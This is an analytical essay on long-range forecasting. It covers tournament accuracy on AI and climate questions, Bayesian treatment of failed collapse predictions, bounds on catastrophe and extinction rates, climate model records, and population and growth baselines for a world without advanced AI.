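The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the tournament's questions with earlier deadlines had known answers by mid-2025. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probabilities they had assigned to the results AI models achieved on three tests and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students.

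| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better, though they were surprised too. One mistake about the general pace of progress would produce all four results, so they are not independent failures. It was still a large mistake, and it matters for the AI row of the 2100 forecasts. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. They also gave only a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030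 that artificial general intelligence exists. Their 2022 figure for AI risk therefore needs adjusting for anyone who now expects such systems much sooner than they did.

By contrast, both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

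Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants did not beat two null models, "nothing changes" and "the trend continues", according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a great deal. The medians may have beaten "nothing changes", but they did not beat "the trend continues". Many of the questions favoured these null models because they asked about rare events that did not occur or about things that change slowly.

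The results so far provide almost no evidence about the background rate of catastrophe. Superforecasters gave a 1.5 percent chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024, and the nuclear experts gave 2 percent. It did not happen, but forecasts this low receive nearly the same Brier score, so it would take many such questions to show which group judged the risk better.

Participants' accuracy on the early questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of catastrophe or extinction, although the organisers had hoped it would show whose long-range views to trust. Participants who did better at reciprocal scoring tended to give lower estimates of risk. The best fifth of the AI experts by this measure put the probability of AI catastrophe at 3 percent instead of 12, but that fifth was only five people. Superforecasters outscored experts on reciprocal scoring only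 because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts with one another.

The very small probabilities deserve the least trust. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of the chance of extinction fell by a factor of about a million. Percentages may pull people towards numbers between 1 and 99, while the "one in" format reminds them of lotteries. The effect is probably weaker for superforecasters, who have more practice with probabilities, but nobody tested that in the tournament. The problem affects a forecast of 4 percent for nuclear catastrophe less than a forecast of 0.0018 percent for extinction by a natural disease.

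### Evidence from longer forecasts

Researchers have scored probability forecasts only over periods nowhere near as long as 78 years. The longest forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored covered 25 years, and they concerned slow-moving variables, chosen to give forecasters a fair chance. Specialists had an advantage in forecasting nuclear proliferation but not changes in national borders, and the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up in the years after 1988.

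If expertise helped with proliferation because specialists knew the countries and their weapons programmes, it may not help much with a question about the whole world in 2100. So the study gives no strong reason to prefer the experts' estimate of 8 percent for nuclear catastrophe to the superforecasters' 4 percent.

Two attempts to score the longer record of futurists, who write about technology and society decades ahead, reached opposite conclusions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the research firm Arb to check predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. On his blog, Cold Takes, he judged their overall record to be fine. Clarke was right about as often as Asimov, though his predictions were less impressive. The software engineer Dan Luu scored a different set of futurists, several of whom did terribly.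 He found that only 3 percent of the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions were accurate, and concluded that futurists' poor record also counts against present-day attempts to predict decades ahead.

The verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the two men looked at different people and neither had an agreed standard for a good score. Karnofsky says he found no clear benchmark and had to judge how hard each prediction had looked. A hit rate of 50 percent is excellent for predictions that seemed unlikely but poor for ones that seemed nearly certain. The forecasters seldom gave probabilities that would show which kind they intended, a problem Muehlhauser also found with other old forecasts.

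Luu's notes on method are more useful here than his percentages. He traces Kaku's failures to treating quantum physics, computers and biotechnology as cures for everything and assuming their progress would stay exponential. John Naisbitt, who followed trends through newspaper reports, seems to have done better, although his predictions were too vague to score. The tournament's participants mostly worked more carefully, starting from past rates and arguing about how far to adjust them. Their method is a reason to take the estimate of 0.1 percent a year more seriously than a futurist's hunch. That reason is weaker for nuclear war, because the past rate was zero and nearly all of the forecast came from the adjustment.

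## What the failed forecasts do and do not show about future risk

Every forecast of a global collapse by a date now past has turned out wrong, but this does not establish that the risk is low. Many people draw that conclusion, which rests on four assumptions, none of which is true without qualification: that missed dates count against forecasts with later dates, that a long quiet period proves the world was safe, that no warning prevented the disaster it described, and that the famous failures are typical of scientific warnings.

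### What a missed date refutes

To update on new evidence using Bayes' rule, a person multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. Suppose that in 1970 someone thought three views were equally likely. On the early-collapse view, there was a 90 percent chance of global collapse by 2000. On the late-collapse view, society would survive until 2030 and then collapse. On the low-risk view, the chance of collapse was a constant 0.1 percent a year.

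| View | Probability in 1970 | Chance it gave to no collapse by 2000 | Probability in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early collapse | 33% | 10% | 5% |
| Late collapse | 33% | 100% | 48% |
| Low risk | 33% | 97% | 47% |

The missed date nearly rules out the early-collapse view but hardly changes the relative odds of the other two, so the late-collapse view becomes more probable than it was in 1970. The Meadows team's conditional forecast, with its deadline of about 2072, is like the late-collapse view because nobody has yet been able to test World3's decline phase.

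A missed date does count against a later forecast if both come from the same method. Suppose a method is either sound, so that its 90 percent forecasts are right about the chance of collapse, or worthless, so that the chance over 30 years is still the low-risk view's 3 percent. Someone who starts with even odds should think the method 9 percent likely to be sound after one miss and 1 percent likely after two. If the method then gives another 90 percent forecast, they should put the chance of collapse at about 11 percent after one miss and 4 percent after two. More misses would bring the figure closer to 3 percent but never below it. Failed forecasts can therefore remove a reason for alarm, but the 3 percent has to come from other evidence.

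This calculation treats the failed forecasts as independent. The Paddocks and Ehrlich made nearly the same argument within a year of each other, so their two failures should count as little more than one.

Forecasters who keep moving the date give another reason for distrust. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) reviewed 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe. The dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, and all 48 were wrong, according to the university's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). The 11 forecasts from before 2000 looked 22 years ahead on average, and the 68 later ones looked 21 years ahead. If they had all described the same approaching disaster, the average for the later ones should have been much shorter.

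### What 81 quiet years prove

The world has had no global catastrophe in the 81 years since 1945. If the hazard rate were a constant h, the chance of such a record would be exp(−81h). The usual 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

h = −ln(0.05)/81 ≈ 3/81 = 3.7% a year

This is the rule of three that some tournament participants used. It rules out very little, because a risk of 3.7 percent a year would mean a more than 90 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100.

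A best estimate also needs a prior, a view of which rates were plausible before looking at the record. Statisticians who want to assume as little as possible often use the Jeffreys prior, which here weights each annual rate h by 1/√h. After t years without an event, it gives an average rate of 0.5/t, as if half an event had occurred. For 81 years, that is about 0.6 percent a year. A prior that treats all rates as equally plausible gives 1/81, or about 1.2 percent, and we can't tell from the record which prior is better.

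The superforecasters' rate of about 0.1 percent is well below both estimates. It could be right, but bringing the upper limit down that far would take about 3,000 event-free years, so it needs support from other evidence.

### The much tighter limit on natural extinction

Humanity has a far longer record of surviving natural hazards. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) applies the same survival formula to the 200,000 years or more that *Homo sapiens* has existed. It calculates the yearly extinction rates at which humanity would have had only a one-in-ten chance, and only a one-in-a-million chance, of surviving that long. The top row of the table applies this method to the years since 1945.

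| Record | Yearly risk is probably below | Yearly risk is almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|
| No global catastrophe for 81 years | 1 in 35 | 1 in 6 |
| No human extinction for 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| The same, counting from fossils 315,000 years old | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| No extinction of the genus *Homo* for 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Other evidence is consistent with these limits. The fossil record suggests that a typical mammal species has at most about a 1 in 550,000 chance of dying out each year. Even on a generous count, mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years.

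The limits apply only to extinction, and only to dangers that have not grown. Air travel, for example, can now spread a natural disease that would once have died out in one valley. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern conditions would have to have made natural disease at least 14 times as dangerous as it used to be for its yearly extinction risk to reach 1 in 1,000.

The limits do not cover nuclear weapons. The paper argues that man-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, and cites President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had between a one in three and an even chance of ending in nuclear war. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, over four times the near-certain limit. But 1962 was unusually dangerous. One such crisis in the 81 years since 1945 adds an average yearly risk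 of about 1 in 240,000, which is within most of the limits in the table. The argument holds only if such crises are frequent or if nuclear war has a higher than one in a thousand chance of killing everyone.

### Can survivors trust their own record?

If humanity had died out 50,000 years ago, nobody would be here to note it. Several philosophers and scientists have argued that our survival so far is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. They call this effect observation selection, and they call the histories that nobody could observe the "anthropic shadow". *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a toy model.

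Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 50 percent chance of a giant eruption, and nine in ten eruptions wipe out all life. About 500 planets will have no eruption, 450 will lose all life, and 50 will have an eruption and survive. Geologists on the 550 living planets will find evidence of an eruption on only one planet in eleven. If they took that share as the risk, they would estimate 9 percent when the true figure is 50 percent.

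The main objection comes from Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, who argues that survival is itself evidence of a low rate, and that this cancels the bias. Suppose geologists on one planet look back over eleven periods and find a single eruption, in the third. If the chance of an eruption is p per period, the probability of that history is

0.1 × p × (1 − p)^10

where 0.1 is the chance of surviving the eruption. That factor is the same whatever p is, so it cancels when the geologists compare two values. The history is 72 times as likely if p is 1 in 11 as it is if p is 1 in 2. A planet with a risk of 1 in 2 would have had only about one chance in 700 of lasting eleven periods at all.

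If the geologists treat their survival as given and consider only how often eruptions occurred, a risk of 1 in 2 becomes about four times as likely as 1 in 11. Thomas replies by imagining an observer on Mars, whose existence does not depend on what happens on Earth. She would count Earth's survival as evidence of a low rate, and Thomas sees no good reason for people on Earth, who have the same record, to conclude anything else. This argument seems right to methodologists who update on all their evidence. But in a large enough universe some observers would survive even if the risk were high, and philosophers still disagree about how much survivors could then infer from their own survival.

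This bias probably has little effect on the estimated limit for human extinction risk, even if the philosophical argument for it is right. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accepted for the sake of argument that only species capable of science can study their own past. In their simplest model, this raises the near-certain limit from 1 in 14,000 to at most about 1 in 12,000. The increase is small because, if extinction rates were very high, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually fast and would have short histories. The bias becomes severe only if science needs a nearly fixed time of close to 200,000 years to develop. They find that implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

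Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom avoided the problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* by using planets' formation dates. If cosmic disasters often sterilized planets, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed fairly late. Even a defender of the effect, Alexey Turchin (not Peter Turchin of the political stress index), thinks in *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022) that in most plausible cases it shortens Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which still leaves millions of years. He worries more that survivors may live in a world where a disaster is overdue and a small human action could trigger it.

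None of this much weakens the evidence from the record since 1945. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave nine tenths alive to record it, so the limit of 3.7 percent a year needs almost no correction. Rode and Fischbeck's claim that apocalyptic forecasts "are observed only in their failure" is strictly true only of extinction, since people survived the fall of Rome and wrote about it.

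### When a warning prevents the disaster

Forecasters often defend a missed date by saying that people heeded the warning. If a warning can prevent a collapse, a miss is weaker evidence against the forecast. In the example with the three views, the chance of no collapse by 2000 was 10 percent under the early-collapse view. Suppose there was also an even chance that the warning would lead people to prevent the collapse. The chance of no collapse under that view would then be 55 percent, and the miss would cut its odds against the low-risk view by a factor of only 1.8, instead of nearly 10.

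But the forecaster has to show that people acted on the warning and that the disaster would otherwise have come. The ozone layer is the best example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to restrict the gases in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later tightened the limits. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency (WMO), reports that levels of ozone-destroying substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the ozone hole appeared.

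Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world without controls on ozone-depleting substances, in which production grew by 3 percent a year. By 2065 that world had lost about two thirds of its ozone. This is only a scenario, and industry might have cut production for other reasons, but scientists had confirmed the underlying chemistry independently of the forecast, through laboratory experiments and atmospheric measurements.

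A single year's ozone hole is a poor test of whether the ozone layer is recovering. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring and attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds that kept the air over Antarctica cold. The 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (roughly 10 to 20 percent) larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

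The ozone layer has not fully recovered either. The WMO expects recovery over Antarctica by about 2066, but *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that leaks from an exempted use of the restricted substances are slowing it. The protocol lets factories use these substances as raw materials for other chemicals, on the assumption that only 0.5 percent would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) puts the possible delay at up to a decade.

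The same defence fails for most of the famous collapse forecasts. Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions would starve whatever anyone did, and the Green Revolution was already under way, so he can't credit it to his warning. Governments did not stop industrial growth after reading *The Limits to Growth*, yet industrial output per person went on rising after 2015, when the book's standard run has it falling steeply. Oil producers did not hold back because of Hubbert's forecast, but drilled more.

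The warnings of Prince Charles, now King Charles III, are harder to judge. According to Rode, he repeatedly warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" if people did not act, and set a new date when the old one passed. By repeating the warning, he implied that people had not done enough, and in that case the collapse should have come. He could answer that the date was a deadline for action and the damage would follow later, but then nobody could have scored the warning when the date passed, so it should not count as a success or a failure.

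Even a successful defence gives some reassurance about future risk, because it shows that governments can act in time. How much reassurance it gives depends on how hard the problem was. A few companies made CFCs, and they soon had substitutes to sell, which is not true of most of the causes that collapse forecasters have named.

### Are the famous failures a fair sample?

People remember the most confident forecasts. *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* reports that about 43 percent of the 79 climate forecasts in its sample mentioned no uncertainty about the date, and that these forecasts tended to have more online search results than the others. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81 percent of their forecasts, while non-scientists did so in less than half of theirs. A list of well-known failures will therefore contain too large a share of overconfident forecasts.

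Forecasts with near dates also expire first. At least 37 of the 48 expired forecasts date from after 2000, since only 11 of the 79 are older. Those 37 must have looked no more than about 20 years ahead. Forecasts of trouble in 2060 have not failed yet, and some may turn out to be right.

Climate models are a fairer test, because researchers have scored them without selecting them for fame. For *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues searched the literature for early papers that projected both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide, and added the main projections from the IPCC's reports. They compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with what happened up to 2017.

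Ten of the 17 projections matched the observed warming within the margin of error, four were too warm, and three were too cool. Part of the error came from the modellers' assumptions about human behaviour. To test the physics separately from those assumptions, the researchers also divided each projection's warming by its forcing, the change in Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. Fourteen of the 17 passed this test.

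James Hansen's 1988 projection, which he presented to the US Senate, shows the difference between an error in a forecast's inputs and an error in its model. His middle scenario, which he thought most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54 percent, partly because its forcing grew 27 percent faster than the real forcing did. For a given forcing, the model overestimated warming by about 21 percent (1.54/1.27 = 1.21), which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

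Hausfather and colleagues also compared the models with a null model, which the tests of World3 did not include. Their skill score is 1 for a perfect projection and 0 for one no better than assuming that temperatures would not change. The average score was 0.69, and Hansen's middle scenario scored 0.48. "No change" is an easy null model to beat in a warming world, and "the trend continues" would have been harder for the projections of the 1990s to beat. In 1970, though, extending the trend would not have predicted the warming, because scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades.

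Some of the early successes were partly lucky. Several climate models from the 1970s left out the oceans' slow uptake of heat, which overstated the rate of warming, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which understated it. These errors roughly cancelled, much as World3's errors in births and deaths did.

Later temperatures have not changed the result. RealClimate's *climate model projections compared to observations*, an ongoing check by climate scientists, extended the comparison to 2020. The year 2024 was the hottest on record to that point, at about 1.5°C above the late nineteenth century. The models have been less accurate for the middle of the lower atmosphere over the tropics, where most of them project faster warming than satellites have measured.

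### Why the climate projections held up

Farmers can switch to a better wheat and manufacturers can replace copper with aluminium, but carbon dioxide absorbs heat in the same way whatever people believe or do. People can change how much of it they emit, and the modellers made many of their worst errors in forecasting those emissions. Most of them overestimated future carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million. Because they stated emissions as a separate assumption, researchers could later substitute the true figures and check whether the rest of the model worked.

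Temperature rises roughly in proportion to forcing, so the warming so far also tests the relationships that matter for the next few decades, whereas observations during World3's growth phase do not test the collapse it projects.

Forecasts that climate change will bring down civilization lack these advantages. They add assumptions about harvests, migration, wars and governments, which people can change and nobody has measured over the relevant range. Fischbeck says the usual mistake is the "leap" from climate events to their consequences. A higher sea level, for example, floods a city only if its people neither build defences nor move. The good record of climate models is a strong reason to trust their estimates of warming for a given path of emissions, but hardly any reason to trust a predicted date for collapse.

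## Estimating the course of the world without advanced AI

The tournament forecasts imply a background risk of about 0.1 percent a year. A baseline also needs estimates of future life expectancy, income growth and population, and all of these depend on what "without advanced AI" means.

### What "without AI" can mean

One possibility is that nobody trains a model more capable than today's, but people keep finding uses for the existing ones. Factories took about forty years after the first power stations opened to get the full benefit of electric motors, so a freeze in AI capabilities could leave decades of gains to come.

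Alternatively, AI might keep improving without anyone building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly everything. Better models might speed up drug design and raise incomes, but might help someone make a biological weapon. Both growth and risk could be higher than under a freeze.

People who argue for a pause usually mean a delay, with the same AI arriving some years later, so the baseline has to cover only the years of delay. A population peak in the 2080s hardly matters for a ten-year delay, but it matters a great deal if nobody ever builds advanced AI.

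Recent trends already include the effects of AI, so they are an imperfect guide to any of these worlds. Output in 2025 and 2026 includes heavy spending on data centres and whatever AI has added to productivity. Older data avoid that problem, but growth in the twentieth century came from a succession of new technologies, such as electricity, antibiotics and computers. If AI is the next of these, a world that gives it up should grow more slowly than the long-run trend, unless some other technology takes its place. Most long-range forecasts do not account for this. They best fit a world in which AI is one more ordinary technology and nobody builds superintelligence.

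### How long people will live

The United Nations expects world life expectancy to rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054, according to GlobeChart's *World Population & Demographics*. That is a gain of about 1.4 years a decade, half the pace of the past thirty years.

Earlier forecasters also wrongly expected progress to slow. In 1973 the UN assumed that life expectancy would never exceed 72.6 years for men or 77.5 for women in any country, according to a demography paper quoted in Bet On It's *Unbelievably Good News*. Japanese women now live to about 87 on average. N-IUSSP's *Increasing (but insufficient?) optimism about future life expectancy* found that official forecasts for five of the six countries it examined had assumed a similar ceiling. Life expectancy had risen only slowly in the 1950s and early 1960s, and the forecasters did not foresee the later fall in deaths from heart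 disease.

The evidence for a slowdown is better this time. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) uses several methods to forecast life expectancy for people born in rich countries between 1939 and 2000. Every method showed slower gains, and more than half of the slowdown came from smaller declines in deaths before the age of five. If everyone who survives infancy lives to 80 and one baby in ten dies, life expectancy is 72, and preventing those deaths adds eight years. If one baby in 250 dies, preventing those deaths adds only about four months. Rich countries have little left to gain this way, though many poor countries still have much to gain.

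Further gains in longevity in rich countries will have to come mostly from lower death rates among older people. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, published in January 2026, points out that many experts in the 1960s also thought the easy gains were over, just before treatment of heart disease improved. Progress against cancer or dementia could prove forecasters wrong again. If AI would speed up that progress, a baseline without AI should allow for it to come later.

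Longer lives will not lower the share of people who die each year. The present rate is about 7.6 per 1,000 only because so much of the world is young. In a population whose size and age structure stay constant, the yearly death rate is one divided by life expectancy, or 12.9 per 1,000 for a life expectancy of 77.4 years. A baseline should therefore use death rates by age rather than the overall rate.

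### How fast incomes will grow

Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics*, used income data for 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. The data end before the current wave of AI, which makes the forecast better suited to this purpose than a newer one might be. They smoothed out fluctuations shorter than about 15 years, then split each country's income in each year into two parts:

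y = f + c

where y is the logarithm of income per person, f is a level that all countries share, and c is the country's distance from it. The shared level rises at a rate that can itself change slowly. Each country drifts back towards a common average, but so slowly that half of a typical rich country's lead would remain after 300 years.

Their central forecast is that world income per person will grow by 2 percent a year for a century, which would multiply it by more than seven. They give a two-in-three chance that growth will average between 1.1 and 3.0 percent. The lower rate would triple income and the higher one would multiply it by 19. For the United States over 50 years, the two-in-three range is 0.6 to 2.7 percent.

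*Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) relies mainly on a survey of economists. Its median forecast is growth of 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If the uncertainty follows a normal curve, there is about a 7 percent chance that growth will average less than 0.5 percent a year. The two forecasts are close, but they aren't independent, because the economists in the survey knew the same history that Müller and colleagues analysed.

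Müller and colleagues also tested their method by hiding the data after 1977 and forecasting the next few decades. About half of the countries ended up in the lowest quarter of their forecast range relative to the shared level, when only a quarter should have. Forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did reasonably well. The test provided little evidence about forecasts of the shared level itself, because there were only six and they overlapped.

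The width of the forecast's range depends partly on an assumption. A century of data shows little about how far the world's long-run growth rate can drift, so the forecasters had to choose a plausible amount. Assuming more drift lowers the median forecast and widens the range. The period since 1900 also includes two world wars and the Great Depression but no event that killed a tenth of humanity, so the forecast allows for slow growth but not for a global catastrophe. The baseline has to account for catastrophe separately, through a hazard rate.

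### How many people there will be

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80 percent chance that world population will peak this century, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. Its central projection is a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then a decline to 10.2 billion in 2100 (United Nations 2024). The projection for 2100 is 700 million lower than it was ten years before. The UN Population Division still presented this edition as its flagship report in 2026.

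Some economists expect a much earlier peak. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) think world fertility has probably already fallen below replacement, the level at which each generation of women has just enough daughters to replace itself. Their model projects that population will peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

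In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso consider what happens after world population peaks. If world fertility fell to the American level of 1.6 children per woman, population would peak at 10.2 billion in 2080 and then fall without stabilizing, according to a review quoted on the blog The Dangerous Economist (2025). At 1.6, each generation of women is about 76 percent as large as the one before. With 28 years between generations, population falls by about 1 percent a year and halves every 70 years.

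Past UN population projections have been fairly accurate over a few decades. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) found that a world projection made forty years earlier was off by 4 percent, although Our World in Data notes that projections from the 1950s were often off by more than 10 percent. Forecasting forty years ahead is relatively easy because many of the people being counted are already alive. The population in 2100 depends much more on children whose parents have not been born yet.

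### Would a shrinking population end growth?

The economist Charles Jones has argued that a falling population could stop economic growth. Everyone can use the same idea at once, unlike a machine, so living standards depend on the total number of ideas. People produce those ideas, so a smaller population produces fewer new ones.

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, begins with a simple version in which the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the population. If income per person now grows at a rate g and the population shrinks at a rate η, growth after t years is

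g × exp(−ηt)

Growth fades away as the population does, and all the growth still to come adds up to g/η. Income per person therefore levels off at

today's income × exp(g/η)

With g and η both at 1 percent, it stops at 2.7 times today's level, while the population keeps falling towards zero. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet".

The limit is lower if ideas get harder to find, as studies of semiconductors, crops and medicines suggest they do. Income then levels off at

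today's income × (1 + βg/η)^(1/β)

where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With β at about 3, income stops only 60 percent above today's level. Another set of values that fits the same studies gives about 90 percent.

Jones estimates that it takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to the limit when ideas get harder to find. Those figures match a population decline of 0.5 percent a year, but he uses 1 percent for the income levels. At 1 percent, his formula gives roughly 50 to 75 years.

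Over 50 years, however, the shrinking population makes little difference. With β at 3, income per person rises by about 30 percent if the population falls by 1 percent a year from the start, and by about 36 percent if it stays constant. Most of the slowdown in the first half-century comes from ideas becoming harder to find. Population matters more later, because with a constant population income never stops growing, though it may grow very slowly. The UN also expects the population to keep rising throughout the next 50 years.

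In Jones's model, governments can escape population decline by encouraging larger families, but only if they act before productivity growth drops to about 0.1 percent a year. After that, each extra person adds so little to the existing stock of knowledge per head that even an ideal government would eventually let the population shrink.

Several economists have replied that the quality of education matters as well as the number of people. *R&D-based Growth in the Post-modern Era* attributes better growth prospects to parents having fewer children and educating each one more. Strulik (2024), in *Long-Run Economic Growth Despite Population Decline*, fitted a model of this kind to American history and found that income per person could grow by nearly 2 percent a year while the population fell by 0.5 percent. Such growth depends on each person's knowledge and skill continuing to rise. Years of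 schooling can't rise forever, so the argument is more convincing for the next century than for the next thousand years.

Tajiri, Nakamura and colleagues (2023) also find that growth can last with a shrinking population, but their model adds education to ordinary capital and has no researchers discovering ideas, so it doesn't directly address Jones's argument. Jones had already considered whether fewer people would grow richer by sharing the existing buildings and machines. These wear out by 3 to 5 percent a year or more, faster than the population is likely to fall, so sharing them would not keep raising capital per person.

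A simpler objection is that only a small part of humanity does research. UNESCO counted the equivalent of about 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018, roughly one person in 860. If that share rose eightfold, the number of researchers could stay the same while the population fell to an eighth of its size. At 1 percent a year, that decline would take about 200 years. Jones leaves this out because everyone in his basic model produces ideas. Lower birth rates in poor countries might even help, since *The Case for Gradual Population Decline* (Adair Turner, 2025) argues that persistently high fertility limits investment in education there.

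Jones says the result is not a forecast and names AI as one thing that could prevent it, by helping to produce ideas. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick also write that AI could change their conclusions. The Empty Planet is therefore more of a concern in a baseline without AI than in a forecast that includes it. Sam Kortum, an economist who discussed Jones's paper at the Hoover Institution in 2022, was less troubled by it. Imagining the last million people on earth, he said he was "not sure I care if they're only 2.7 times richer than us".

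### Do depopulation forecasts repeat the old mistakes?

Forecasters today see nothing that would bring birth rates back up, just as forecasters in the 1960s saw nothing that would bring them down quickly. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick studied fertility in 236 countries since 1950, separating a worldwide trend from each country's own. They found that 219 of the national trends were negative and none was levelling off.

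The evidence for continued low fertility goes beyond the current trend. Yearly birth rates can mislead because they drop when women postpone having children and recover when they have them later. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) therefore looks at how many children women born in the same years had in their lifetimes. Wherever that number had fallen to a low level, it had not recovered. Policies to encourage births often affected the yearly rates without changing the lifetime totals much.

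But this record covers only a few decades, and the most alarming projections cover centuries. According to the abstract of *Long-term population projections* (2024), any stable future population would depend on when fertility starts to rise towards replacement. A population of 10 billion that shrank by 1 percent a year would level off at about 6 billion if the decline ended after 50 years, and at about 1.4 billion if it ended after 200.

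Groups with large families could also end the decline. Jones mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. Suppose such groups made up 0.1 percent of 10 billion people and grew by 2 percent a year, while everyone else declined by 1 percent. World population would fall for some 200 years, to about 1.9 billion, and then grow again. This assumes that nearly all the children stay in their group and have large families themselves, which often doesn't happen.

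A small population would be more vulnerable to extinction, as Spears and Geruso (2023) worry in *With a Whimper*, but a population shrinking by 1 percent a year would take nearly 700 years to fall from 10 billion people to 10 million. Population also falls by about 1 percent a year in the version of World3 that Nordhaus examined, but there hunger and disease kill people and industry fails. Incomes could still rise during a decline caused by low birth rates, so it would not be the same kind of collapse.

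The overpopulation forecasters were roughly right about world population in 1980, but the mass starvation they predicted didn't happen, because farmers changed what they grew. By analogy, the claim that world population will shrink deserves more trust than the claim that progress will stop as a result. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick are far more cautious than Ehrlich was. They say they do not know whether fertility will recover, and warn that in such unfamiliar territory "the pretense of knowledge is the most dangerous temptation".

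### Warming under present policies

The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in November 2025 that present policies would warm the world to about 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement ten years earlier, similar estimates were between 3 and 3.5°C. The physics behind these estimates has proved accurate, so most of the drop reflects new policies and cheaper clean energy.

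Economists disagree much more about the damage. *Uncertain impacts on economic growth when stabilizing global temperatures*, a 2018 study, estimated that income per person in 2100 would be about 8 percent lower with 1.5°C of warming and 13 percent lower with 2°C, compared with no further warming. The 95 percent ranges included zero loss. If damage kept rising at the same rate, the loss would be about 21 percent at 2.8°C. If income per person would otherwise grow 1.5 percent a year and reach 3 times today's level in 2100, it would still reach 2.4 times after that loss.

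Some estimates are lower and others higher. In 2024, Lint Barrage and William Nordhaus put the loss from 3°C of warming at about 3 percent of world output. The same year, Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated a loss of 12 percent for each degree. They compared world output with swings in global temperature, which they consider a better guide to extreme weather than the local temperatures used in most earlier work. A third estimate from 2024, published in *Nature*, put the loss of income at 19 percent by mid-century. Its authors retracted it in December 2025, after critics showed that faulty data from Uzbekistan had inflated the result.

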